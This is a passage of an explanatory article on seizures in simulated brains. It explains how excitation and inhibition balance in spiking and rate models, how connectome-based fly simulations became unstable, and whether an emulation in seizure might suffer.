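# Seizures in Simulated Brains: Runaway Excitation and What It Might Feel Like

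## Seizures, simulated neurons and the question they raise

An epileptic seizure is a passing episode of signs or symptoms caused by abnormal, excessive or synchronous activity in the brain. The International League Against Epilepsy and the International Bureau for Epilepsy agreed on this definition in *Epileptic seizures and epilepsy* (2005). Signs are what other people can observe, and symptoms are what the person feels. Networks of simulated neurons can develop similar activity. In runaway excitation, firing triggers more firing and grows until something other than normal inhibition limits it. In hypersynchrony, many of the neurons fire together far more than in normal waking activity.

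Runaway excitation in a small model is a technical nuisance. It might be more than that in a whole-brain emulation, a simulation meant to reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. If such an emulation had a seizure, would anyone suffer? The seizure might stop all experience. It might instead cause terror, since some human seizures begin with fear, or leave a partial state, such as a stray sensation or emotion that the emulation could no longer report.

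The question depends on the disputed assumption that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain could have experiences at all. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an article on the ethics of emulation, grants that the idea of suffering computers sounds a bit ridiculous, and that some scientists would agree. The philosophical case for the assumption usually relies on functionalism, roughly the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulations, reports Eric Mandelbaum's argument that functionalism and related theories have serious problems.

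### How a neuron fires

A neuron's branching dendrites collect signals from other cells. The cell body, or soma, combines them, and if the total is large enough, the neuron sends its own signal down a long fibre called the axon. That signal is a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues explain in the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* that all the spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so their number and timing carry information but their shape does not.

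Neurons connect at synapses. At the most common kind, an arriving spike makes the axon release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into a tiny gap. Receptors on the receiving neuron bind the chemical and open channels, ions flow in, and the voltage across the neuron's membrane shifts. This shift makes the neuron more likely to spike if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory.

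At rest, the inside of a neuron sits at about −65 millivolts relative to its surroundings, and the threshold for a spike is 20 to 30 millivolts higher. A single excitatory input contributes only about 1 millivolt. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 input spikes must arrive within a short window to trigger a spike. A neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others, so each spike reaches many cells but has little effect on any one of them. Whether a burst of activity spreads or dies out therefore depends on how many excitatory spikes coincide and how much inhibition arrives with them. Firing rate is also limited by a brief refractory period after each spike, during which even very strong input cannot produce another.

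### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most large simulations do not model all this chemistry. Many use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps the summing of inputs, the gradual loss of charge and the threshold, and drops nearly everything else. The derivation, in the *Integrate-And-Fire Models* section of *Neuronal Dynamics*, treats the cell membrane as a simple electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, but it is an imperfect insulator, so charge also leaks away through a resistance. Input current splits between charging the membrane and leaking out, which gives

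$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -[u(t) - u_{\text{rest}}] + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the membrane potential at time $t$, $u_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value, $I(t)$ is the input current and $R$ is the leak resistance. The membrane time constant $\tau_m$ is $R$ times the membrane's capacitance $C$, and is around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away.

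The equation never produces a spike by itself, so the model adds one whenever $u$ reaches a threshold $\vartheta$. The program records the time of the spike and resets $u$ to a lower value $u_r$, from which it again follows the equation. Under a constant current $I_0$, the voltage climbs towards $u_{\text{rest}} + R I_0$. The neuron fires repeatedly if that level is above the threshold and never fires if it is below.

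Because of the leak, the timing of inputs matters as well as their number. Suppose the threshold is 25 millivolts above rest and each input spike adds 1 millivolt. Twenty-five inputs arriving at once will fire the neuron. If the same inputs arrive one every 10 milliseconds, the voltage will never rise more than about 1.6 millivolts above rest, because nearly two thirds of each contribution leaks away before the next arrives. Neurons that fire together therefore drive their targets much harder than the same neurons firing out of step, even at the same average rate. This is why hypersynchrony and runaway excitation are separate ideas, although one can lead to the other.

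A spiking network joins many such neurons through weighted connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one for the central brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons. Every neuron follows the same equation with the same constants: a resting potential of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts and a refractory period of 2.2 milliseconds. When one neuron spikes, the effect reaches its targets 1.8 milliseconds later and fades over about 5 milliseconds. The number of synapses between two cells sets the size of the effect, and the sending cell's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. They took nearly all the constants from earlier work on flies. They had to choose only one freely, the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts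 for all of the roughly 50 million synaptic connections.

### What a connectome leaves out

They needed such a number because their wiring data contained little about the molecules that help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. The data came from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Making one destroys the brain. Researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, photograph these under an electron microscope and use software to trace each cell through the stack, with people correcting the mistakes. This shows which neurons connect to which others, and at how many points. But as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, electron microscopy captures little about which neurotransmitters a cell uses, which receptors its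 synapses have or how its ion channels are distributed.

In *Connectomes*, a review centred on the fruit fly, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) give a longer list of gaps. Synapse counts do not translate directly into functional strength. A wiring diagram cannot specify how each neuron behaves over time, how excitable its membrane is or how its synapses change with use. It also lacks gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and the state of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for instance) that changes how whole circuits respond. The lack of gap junctions matters for simulating seizures because Gerstner and colleagues mention their suspected role in synchronizing neurons. Gerstner and colleagues' textbook sets aside glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as not directly involved in information processing, while Kyllmann and Keesey count them as active participants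 in how circuits form, change and stay balanced.

Nobody yet knows which of these details a faithful model needs, but for seizures the missing strengths are an obvious worry. A network's stability depends on how excitation compares with inhibition, and a modeller working from a connectome has to estimate both. Every neuron in the fly model is also silent until something drives it, so Shiu and colleagues warn that the model may do badly on circuits where inhibition is constantly active in the living animal.

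### When a simulation counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", two terms often used interchangeably, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In this strict sense, a simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its inner workings can be anything. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

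The difference is partly one of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales: accuracy of wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. On the scale for detail within each neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model ranks one step below the top level, where each neuron has several electrical compartments. They measure faithfulness, or how well a model's predictions match the biological brain, separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Their survey does not address questions of consciousness.

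An unstable emulation is a whole or partial brain emulation whose activity has become runaway or hypersynchronous. A good emulation of a person with epilepsy ought to have seizures for the same reasons the person does. An emulation of a healthy brain might have them only because somebody set the excitatory synapses too strong. In that case, the emulation differs from the brain it copies, so evidence from human patients applies to it less reliably.

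### Kinds of seizure

*Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) sets out the International League Against Epilepsy's current scheme, which covers only clinical seizures and omits abnormal discharges that appear only on a recording. "Seizure" is therefore a slightly loaded word for a simulation, because an emulation without a body cannot convulse and we don't know whether it has symptoms.

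Neurologists call events during a seizure ictal and those just after it, such as confusion and headache, postictal. A focal seizure starts in a network on one side of the brain and may spread. A generalized seizure rapidly engages networks on both sides from its start. Picard (2023), in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, describes a generalized seizure as affecting the whole cortex of both hemispheres, but under the League's definition the networks do not include the entire cortex. If some cortex is not involved, it might still support some experience.

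Absence seizures are generalized seizures that last seconds and cause a blank stare and a lapse of consciousness, often with small movements such as blinking, but no convulsion. A tonic-clonic seizure is a convulsion in which the muscles first stiffen (the tonic phase) and then jerk rhythmically (the clonic phase), with the pauses between jerks growing longer. It may be generalized from the start or spread from a focus. When it spreads, consciousness is impaired and then lost as the activity comes to involve both hemispheres.

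Before any of that, a person with focal seizures may have an aura, the felt beginning of the seizure, while the discharge is still limited and often with no outward sign. Picard's examples include fear rising from the stomach, déjà vu, hallucinated sounds or smells, and persistent intrusive thoughts. What a person feels depends on which neurons the discharge involves, and it stays much the same from one seizure to the next. Beniczky and colleagues list fear, guilt, sadness, mirth and bliss among the emotions that can occur in a seizure. Abnormal firing can evidently create experiences as well as abolish them, and their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) can be positive or negative. Cavanna and Ali (2011), in *Epilepsy*, likewise describe seizures as altering both a person's level of awareness and the subjective content of consciousness.

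### What "loss of consciousness" can mean

When a witness says that someone lost consciousness in a seizure, one of three things may have happened. The person may have had no experiences. They may have had experiences but been unable to respond to questions or events. Or they may have had experiences, and perhaps responded, but kept no memory of them.

Suffering depends on the first of these, which no doctor can observe directly. The official classification relies on the other two. Beniczky and colleagues define consciousness operationally, by awareness, which they assess through later recall, and by responsiveness, which they test with verbal and motor tasks. If either is impaired in any way, they classify the seizure as one with impaired consciousness. The rule works in a clinic, where different doctors need to classify the same seizure the same way, but it does not measure experience.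 They also caution that a patient may fail to recall a seizure because of isolated amnesia, or fail to respond because of temporary paralysis or an inability to understand speech.

A seizure can be classified as impairing consciousness even when the person is still experiencing something. In one worked example, a 25-year-old woman has seizures that begin with an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. She can hear people talking, but realizes afterwards that she could not tell what they were saying. Witnesses report that she responds neither to speech nor to touch. The classification puts this under impaired consciousness, although she was plainly experiencing something, because she can describe it. In another example, an eight-year-old boy sees coloured dots and stripes on his left side and remembers nothing after that, while witnesses see his head turn, his body stiffen and all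 his limbs jerk. His lack of memory does not establish that he stopped having experiences after the dots.

A simulated brain can fail these clinical tests for reasons unrelated to seizures. A model with no body, real or virtual, cannot answer a question or move a hand, and one whose synaptic weights never change cannot store a lasting memory in them. A model with both limits would count as unresponsive and amnesic even when running normally, so the same results during an instability would not be evidence that experience had stopped.

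## How excitation runs away in a network

Excitatory neurons that connect to one another amplify their own activity. Inhibition keeps this amplification in check only if it is strong enough and arrives soon enough. Both requirements follow from a model with two variables, the average firing rate of a population of excitatory neurons, $r_E$, and that of a population of inhibitory neurons, $r_I$. The model is a simplified form of the Wilson-Cowan model, a standard description of cortical activity. *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics* (Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure, 2025) uses the Wilson-Cowan model to study how the cortex keeps its firing rates steady.

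### Two conditions for stability

Each population's rate decays if nothing sustains it, rises with the excitation it receives and falls with the inhibition:

$$\tau_E \frac{dr_E}{dt} = -r_E + w_{EE}\,r_E - w_{EI}\,r_I + h_E$$

$$\tau_I \frac{dr_I}{dt} = -r_I + w_{IE}\,r_E - w_{II}\,r_I + h_I$$

Here the excitatory population excites itself with strength $w_{EE}$ and the inhibitory population with strength $w_{IE}$. The inhibitory population inhibits the excitatory one with strength $w_{EI}$ and itself with strength $w_{II}$. Each weight combines the strength of the synapses with how steeply the receiving neurons' firing rises with their input. The terms $h_E$ and $h_I$ are external inputs, and the time constants $\tau_E$ and $\tau_I$ set how quickly each population responds. The equations hold only at moderate rates, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate or faster than its refractory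 period allows.

If inhibition stayed fixed and $w_{EE}$ exceeded 1, a small rise in $r_E$ would grow, because each unit of extra activity would evoke more than one further unit. *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses* defines a circuit as inhibition-stabilized if its excitatory neurons are unstable in this way on their own but the circuit is stable when inhibition can respond.

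To find out when inhibition succeeds, take the circuit at a steady state and disturb it slightly. The disturbances $x_E$ and $x_I$ obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x_E \\ x_I \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{w_{EE}-1}{\tau_E} & -\dfrac{w_{EI}}{\tau_E} \\[2ex] \dfrac{w_{IE}}{\tau_I} & -\dfrac{w_{II}+1}{\tau_I} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_E \\ x_I \end{pmatrix}$$

They grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ solves $\lambda^2 - T\lambda + \Delta = 0$. $T$ is the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) and $\Delta$ is its determinant. Every disturbance dies out exactly when $T$ is negative and $\Delta$ is positive. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* applies the same test to two populations that share one time constant. With separate time constants, a positive determinant requires

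$$w_{EI}\,w_{IE} > (w_{EE}-1)(w_{II}+1)$$

and a negative trace requires

$$\frac{w_{EE}-1}{\tau_E} < \frac{w_{II}+1}{\tau_I}$$

The determinant condition requires the loop by which excitation recruits its own inhibition, whose strength is the product $w_{EI}\,w_{IE}$, to outweigh the excitatory population's surplus self-excitation. The trace condition concerns timing. Excitation on its own must grow more slowly (the rate on the left) than a disturbance of the inhibitory population fades (the rate on the right).

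With $w_{EE} = 3$, $w_{II} = 1$, $w_{EI} = w_{IE} = 2.5$, $\tau_E = 20$ ms and $\tau_I = 10$ ms, the circuit meets both the strength condition ($6.25 > 4$) and the timing condition ($0.1 < 0.2$ per millisecond). It is therefore stable, although its excitatory neurons alone would not be. A disturbance decays with a time constant of 20 ms while oscillating at about 15 Hz.

If $w_{EI}$ is cut to 1.5, the inhibitory loop falls to 3.75, below the 4 it must exceed for stability, and one of the two values of $\lambda$ turns positive. Activity then grows without oscillating, doubling roughly every 62 ms, until the neurons approach their maximum rate. This is runaway excitation through loss of inhibition. A drug that blocks inhibitory receptors can cause it in brain tissue, and a modeller can cause it by setting the inhibitory synapses too weak. The margin in this example is small, since any $w_{EI}$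 below 1.6 makes the network unstable.

With $w_{EI}$ back at 2.5 and the inhibitory population slowed to $\tau_I = 30$ ms, inhibition is again strong enough, but the timing condition fails (0.1 against 0.067). Excitation climbs well before inhibition catches up, and inhibition then outlasts the excitation that caused it. The activity oscillates at about 9 Hz, and each peak rises almost six times as far above the steady state as the one before. This is a route to hypersynchrony, because the neurons surge and fall quiet together. Someone building an emulation could make this mistake even with every synaptic strength correct, because a connectome does not contain the time constants.

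Healthy cortex produces rhythms at around 40 Hz through the same exchange between excitation and inhibition, so an oscillation is not in itself a fault. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure chose their model's time constants so that it would oscillate at about that frequency near the edge of stability. They also cite evidence that healthy cortex operates close to that edge. If it does, a faithful emulation would have to as well, and small errors could make it unstable.

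### The states of a spiking network

A rate model cannot show whether individual neurons fire in step. Brunel's *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons* (2000) studies this in randomly connected leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, mostly by mathematical analysis, and checks the results with a simulation of 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory cells. Three quantities largely determine the network's behaviour. The first is $g$, the strength of an inhibitory synapse relative to an excitatory one. Each neuron has four times as many excitatory inputs as inhibitory ones, so excitation and inhibition cancel at $g = 4$. The second is the drive from outside the network, relative to the level that would just bring a neuron to threshold without input from other neurons in the network. The third is the delay between a spike and its effect.

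With inhibition dominant and weak drive, the network can be almost silent. With moderate drive it enters the asynchronous irregular state, in which the overall rate is nearly constant while each neuron fires at unpredictable moments. Brunel notes that irregular firing at low rates is common in living cortex. When excitation dominates, neurons fire at very high rates and as regularly as clocks, either in step or out of step. Other settings produce rhythms across the whole network to which each neuron contributes only now and then. Brunel simulated four cases:

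| Inhibition, $g$ | Outside drive (threshold = 1) | Whole network | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Nearly complete synchrony | Regular, high rates |
| 5 | 2 | Roughly constant activity | Irregular, 38 spikes per second |
| 6 | 4 | Rhythm at 180 Hz | Irregular, 61 spikes per second |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | Rhythm at 22 Hz | Irregular, 5.5 spikes per second |

Brunel calls a state synchronous if the network's overall firing rate varies over time. That is a much weaker condition than hypersynchrony, and only the case with $g = 3$ clearly looks like a network in seizure.

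In the asynchronous irregular state, the average firing rate is approximately

$$\nu_0 = \frac{\nu_{\text{ext}} - \nu_{\text{thr}}}{g/4 - 1}$$

where $\nu_{\text{ext}}$ is the outside drive and $\nu_{\text{thr}}$ its threshold level, 10 spikes per second at each outside synapse in the simulated network. For $g = 5$ and twice the threshold drive, the formula predicts 40 spikes per second, close to the simulated 38. With $g = 4.5$ it predicts 80, so a 10% error in the strength of inhibition doubles the firing rate, and the rate climbs ever more steeply as $g$ approaches 4.

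When $g$ is below 4, only the refractory period limits how fast the neurons fire. For cells with 4,000 excitatory inputs of 0.2 millivolts each and $g = 3$, Brunel's approximation gives 475 spikes per second out of a possible 500. The rate then hardly depends on the outside drive.

Delays affect synchrony more than they affect runaway. Brunel first gave every connection the same delay and then drew the delays at random from a range. Even a narrow range eliminated the near-complete synchrony at low $g$, but the neurons still fired close to their maximum rate. A model that uses one delay throughout, like the fruit fly model described earlier, lacks a source of variety that helps to prevent synchrony.

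### How a brief input can have a lasting effect

In parts of Brunel's map, a network can settle into more than one state at the same settings. With $g$ below 4 and weak drive, silence and near-saturation are both stable. An intermediate rate between them is unstable, so activity below it tends to die away and activity above it tends to climb to saturation. When Brunel gave excitatory and inhibitory neurons different properties, near-saturation could also coexist with ordinary low activity. Such a bistable network can run normally until a brief input pushes it into near-saturation, where it stays after the input ends, even though none of its connections have changed.

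Protachevicz, Borges and colleagues (2019), in *Bistable firing pattern in a neural network model*, simulated a network of 1,000 neurons, 80% of them excitatory. As they strengthened the excitatory synapses, the network went from scattered single spikes to synchronized bursts. When they weakened the synapses again, the bursts continued well below the strength at which bursting had begun. In the range where either pattern could persist, a pulse of current to every neuron could start synchronized bursting that continued after the pulse, and a small current to fewer than 10% of the neurons could suppress it. At other settings of the model, weaker inhibition turned scattered spikes into synchronized bursts without much change in the average firing rate, so an alarm based only on that rate could miss the change.

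Because a network can be bistable, an emulation that behaves well during an hour of undisturbed testing may still have a second stable state that the test didn't reach. Few of Protachevicz and colleagues' runs in the bistable region ended in synchrony. They compare this to the rarity of seizures relative to normal activity.

A network can also change abruptly because its settings drift across a boundary. Du, Vegh and Reutens (2019), in *Small changes in synaptic gain lead to seizure-like activity in neuronal network*, found a sharp boundary between weak, asynchronous activity and strong, rhythmic activity in a model of the layers of the cortex. Small increases in the strength of excitatory synapses caused strong oscillation when the network was near this boundary. They also simulated the loss of inhibition in Dravet syndrome, a severe genetic epilepsy. A large loss always caused intense firing,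 and a small one could have a large effect if the network was close to the boundary. In *Neurostimulation stabilizes spiking neural networks by disrupting seizure-like oscillatory transitions*, a small, sudden increase in the input to the excitatory cells sent a network of 10,000 neurons into synchronous oscillation, and random noise could prevent this by spreading out the neurons' spikes in time. A simulation that leaves out the randomness of real synapses might therefore be more prone to synchrony than the brain it copies.

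### Why "too much excitation" is an incomplete diagnosis

Excitatory synapses also drive the inhibitory neurons, so weakening excitation there can destabilize a network. In the worked example above, reducing the excitatory weight $w_{IE}$ from 2.5 to 1.5 gives the same inhibitory loop, 3.75, as reducing $w_{EI}$ did, and excitation runs away just as fast. Van Drongelen (2005) reported in *Emergent epileptiform activity in neural networks with weak excitatory synapses* that weak excitation can also lead to seizure-like activity in much more detailed models of the cortex.

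Synchrony does not require excitatory neurons. In *Fast global oscillations in networks of integrate-and-fire neurons with low firing rates*, Brunel and Hakim simulated 5,000 neurons that inhibited one another and received excitation only from outside. A chance rise in activity increased inhibition about 2 ms later, which lowered activity. Inhibition then fell, and activity rose again. The network oscillated with a period of about 7 ms, while each neuron fired only about five times a second. The rhythm appeared when inhibition was strong enough, so adding more would have made it worse. The oscillation was too mild to count as a seizure, but it shows that more inhibition does not cure every kind of synchrony.

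Inhibition also affects how far a discharge travels. Hall and Kuhlmann (2013), in *Mechanisms of Seizure Propagation in 2-Dimensional Centre-Surround Recurrent Networks*, modelled a patch of cortex 2 mm across, with 2,500 excitatory and 625 inhibitory neurons. They fed a constant current into 16 excitatory cells at the centre to imitate an epileptic focus. Under normal settings, the activity stayed near the centre. They then weakened the inhibitory synapses throughout the patch, as drugs do when they block receptors for GABA, the cortex's main inhibitory neurotransmitter. Once inhibition fell below a threshold, waves spread outwards. In slices of brain tissue, such waves travel at up to 100 mm per second.

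In other slices, kept in fluid low in magnesium, excitation spreads much more slowly, at 0.1 to 10 mm per second and often in steps. Hall and Kuhlmann reproduced this slow spread mainly by letting inhibitory synapses weaken with use. At first, the neurons around the focus were inhibited strongly enough to contain the excitation. Their inhibitory synapses then weakened faster than the excitatory ones, and excitation spread to the next patch, where inhibition held it back until those synapses weakened too. A real patch would contain far more neurons than the simulated one, so the exact speeds are less reliable than the explanation.

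Inhibition may have different effects in different places during the same seizure. UChicago Medicine's *New research provides detailed look at how epileptic seizures are sustained* describes research on human seizures in which inhibition failed within a small area. Across a larger area, it still contributed to the oscillations that doctors see on their recordings and provided a way for the seizure to stop.

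### A simulated focal seizure from onset to end

*A model for focal seizure onset, propagation, evolution, and progression* (Liou et al., 2020) simulates a focal seizure from start to finish. It treats the cortex as a flat sheet of excitatory neurons. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits neurons over a slightly wider area, through inhibitory cells that the model does not represent in detail. A sixth of the inhibition acts on the whole sheet regardless of distance. The sheet never has a seizure unprompted, so Liou and colleagues started one by applying a current to a small circle of neurons for three seconds.

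Two slow processes shape what follows. The first is a build-up of chloride. GABA inhibits a neuron largely by opening channels through which chloride ions flow in, and this works only while the cell contains little chloride. Under heavy inhibition, chloride enters faster than the cell can pump it out, and inhibition weakens. The second is a slow potassium current. Intense firing switches it on, and it makes the neuron harder to excite. Both processes develop over about five seconds, hundreds of times more slowly than the membrane potential changes.

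At onset, the current creates a patch of continuous firing that sustains itself after the current stops. Inhibition around the patch's edge blocks it from spreading. But the neurons at the edge receive the heaviest inhibition, so chloride accumulates in them until inhibition fails and they start firing too. They then send strong inhibition to the neurons just beyond them, and the process repeats. The boundary of the seizure advances slowly, and in human recordings the same kind of wavefront moves at less than 1 mm per second.

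The neurons first fire continuously, which corresponds to the tonic phase, until the potassium current grows strong enough to interrupt them. They then alternate between bursts and silence, which corresponds to the clonic phase. Each burst starts at the wavefront and sweeps back towards where the seizure began, about 170 times faster than the wavefront moves outwards. Liou and colleagues point out that such waves cross a large area so quickly that the activity looks simultaneous on ordinary recordings. Some of the apparent hypersynchrony of a seizure may therefore be fast travelling waves.

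The inhibition that acts on the whole sheet ends the seizure. As the seizure covers more of the cortex, this inhibition grows and the wavefront slows. Eventually the wavefront moves too slowly to keep ahead of the potassium current, and it disappears. Bursts continue for a while in the area it crossed, but they come further apart, and each longer silence gives the neurons more time to clear their chloride. Inhibition recovers, the bursts weaken, and after the last one, activity stops abruptly everywhere.

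The settings for these slow processes determine whether a seizure can start and stop. When neurons cleared chloride with a time constant of three seconds or less, no self-sustaining seizure formed. At six seconds or more, the seizure spread until it reached the edge of the modelled tissue. A very strong potassium current kept seizures from starting, and a weaker one prolonged the tonic phase.

Some simulated seizures did not end, even with settings that normally let them. When Liou and colleagues added random background input, the activity in three of ten runs curled into spiral waves after the wavefront disappeared, and continued indefinitely. They compare this to status epilepticus, a seizure that does not stop on its own. In one of these runs, a strong 30 ms pulse of excitation to the entire sheet ended the seizure by activating all the neurons at once, but a pulse half as strong did not.

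The human evidence for the model comes from four seizures in two patients, recorded with tiny electrodes. Liou and colleagues left out five other patients, who had generalized seizures or whose electrodes lay outside the core of the seizure. The least secure part of the model is its account of how seizures end, which relies on widespread inhibition that few experiments have described. Liou and colleagues suggest that other things could have the same effect, including a shortage of oxygen when a seizure disrupts breathing and circulation. A seizure in an emulation without a simulated blood supply could not end that way.

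The account of how inhibition fails does not depend on chloride. Liou and colleagues replaced the chloride with an abstract variable that reduces inhibition after heavy use and recovers over seconds, and every stage of the seizure still appeared. They also reproduced the stages in a network of 2,000 spiking neurons with the same slow processes. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire network has no such processes, so runaway excitation in one need not have a tonic phase, a clonic phase or an end. This matters for the welfare of anything that might be experiencing it.

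A seizure can also make the network more likely to have another. In one version of the model, synapses strengthened when the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one. The inward waves strengthened connections running towards the centre of the seizure by up to a third in a single episode. Afterwards, background activity that had been harmless could start a seizure in the same place. An emulation that can learn might therefore develop epilepsy from a single wrong setting and still have it after somebody corrects the setting.

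### Stabilizers a modeller can add

In short-term synaptic depression, a synapse transmits less after recent use. Hall and Kuhlmann model it as a fall in the probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter. Each spike multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, and between spikes it recovers towards its resting value. At high firing rates, the effect of each spike is roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so a neuron that doubles its firing delivers hardly any more excitation in total. This limits the feedback. Depression at excitatory synapses therefore restrains runaway excitation, but in Hall and Kuhlmann's simulations, depression at inhibitory synapses let the seizure spread.

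Adaptation makes a neuron harder to fire after it has been firing. In Protachevicz and colleagues' model, each spike adds 70 picoamperes of opposing current to the neuron, which fades with a time constant of 300 ms. Liou and colleagues combine a rising spike threshold with their slow potassium current. Because adaptation builds up only after neurons have fired, it may be too slow to prevent the runaway in the worked example, where activity doubles every 62 ms. It can end the surge early, but activity can surge again when the opposing current fades. Adaptation may therefore turn continuous firing into repeated bursts, as it does in Liou and colleagues' simulated seizure.

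Inhibitory plasticity adjusts the inhibitory synapses to keep excitatory neurons near a target rate, $\rho$. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure use a rule of the form

$$\tau_{\text{homeo}} \frac{dw_{EI}}{dt} = r_E - \rho$$

Inhibition strengthens while the excitatory neurons fire above the target and weakens while they fire below it. The time constant $\tau_{\text{homeo}}$ is much longer than those of the neurons, so the rule does little against a sudden seizure and is more useful for tuning a network beforehand. In the example with $w_{EI} = 1.5$, it would keep strengthening inhibition past 1.6, where control returns.

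The same rule would not stop the growing 9 Hz oscillation, because $w_{EI}$ does not appear in the timing condition. Stronger inhibition would only make the oscillation faster. Lowering $w_{EE}$ below about 2.3 would stop it, and some neurons similarly scale down all their excitatory synapses when they fire too much. Others raise their firing threshold. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure found that combining such mechanisms kept firing rates steady and disturbed the network's normal rhythms less than relying on one mechanism alone.

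These rules respond only to the firing rate, regardless of why it changes. If part of an emulation lacked its usual input, perhaps because the modeller did not simulate the eyes or spinal cord, its neurons would fire below their target rate. The rules would then weaken inhibition and strengthen excitation there, which could push a quiet region towards the instability they were meant to prevent.

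## Runaway activity in simulations built from real brains

Several groups have measured the wiring of a real brain and run it as a spiking network. In two of the resulting models, both of the fruit fly, neurons kept exciting one another even though the modellers didn't intend it. Other groups have deliberately simulated epilepsy, mostly in models of the human brain. Only the unintended cases provide much evidence of how easily an emulation could become unstable by mistake, because a modeller who wants a seizure can choose settings that produce one.

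### A fly brain that inhibition could not calm

The earlier accident happened in a network of 20,089 neurons, between 13% and 20% of the fly's total. Huang, Wang and colleagues described the network in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019). They built it from images of single neurons, each from a different fly, which they aligned in a standard brain. The images did not show synapses, so they inferred a connection where one cell's axon passed within 13 micrometres of another cell's dendrites at enough points. They tested this rule on 442 neurons whose connections other researchers had already worked out, and it found 71% of those connections.

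The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire cells. Each received a small random current, enough to make it fire about once every four minutes on its own. When the inhibitory and excitatory synapses were equally strong, the network's average firing rate climbed to nearly 100 spikes per second within one second. Huang and colleagues then varied the strength of inhibition from a tenth to a hundred times that of excitation. Stronger inhibition lowered the firing rates and delayed the surge, but the network was unstable at every setting. Once a surge began, it never stopped, perhaps because these simple neurons lack the slow processes that help to end a real seizure.

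They call this activity seizure-like, meaning that the average firing rate rises rapidly to more than one spike per second. That threshold is low, since neurons in a healthy brain often fire faster, but it is still hundreds of times the rate at which these neurons fired without input from one another. At equal strengths, the network's average rate far exceeded the threshold.

The wiring explains part of the failure. Some excitatory neurons received few inhibitory connections, so strengthening those connections did little to restrain them. Many inhibitory neurons inhibited one another, so strengthening inhibition also suppressed the neurons that produced it.

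Short-term synaptic depression worked better. Huang and colleagues set inhibition at ten times the strength of excitation and added depression to every synapse. When the synapses recovered with a time constant above 125 milliseconds, seizure-like activity took up half or less of each ten-second run, generally in episodes of no more than a few seconds. They describe the network as stabilized. It was more stable, but it still had short bouts of the activity that had previously continued without end.

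Huang and colleagues gave the same treatment to a shuffled copy of the network, in which every connection kept its source and strength but went to a random target. Depression did not stabilize the copy, even with a recovery time of 1,000 milliseconds. Some feature of the real wiring's arrangement evidently helped depression stabilize the original network, but they did not identify which.

Much of the original instability may have come from how the model treated glutamate rather than from the fly. The model contained 5,998 neurons that release glutamate, and Huang and colleagues treated all of them as excitatory, as they would be in a mammal. More recent fly models, including the one by Shiu and colleagues, treat glutamate as inhibitory, which matches measurements from the antennal lobe, the fly's first centre for smell. If glutamate is inhibitory in most of the fly's brain, nearly two thirds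 of the excitatory neurons in the 2019 model should have been inhibitory. Huang and colleagues mention that flies have inhibitory glutamate receptors and that the model would need updating.

Huang and colleagues also found a fault that no living brain could have. The simulation advances in small time steps, and a few neurons received so much inhibition in one step that their voltage fell far below the level at which inhibition should stop lowering it. In the next step, further inhibition raised the voltage instead, and could raise it enough to make the neuron fire. They prevented this by capping how much a neuron's voltage could change in one step. An emulation could have every biological detail right and still become unstable because of a similar numerical error.

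### A smell circuit that stays on

Electron microscopy has since removed much of the guesswork about which neurons connect. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, built from a map of one female fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. The team took every constant unchanged from the model by Shiu and colleagues to find out how much of the fly's behaviour follows from its wiring without adjustments.

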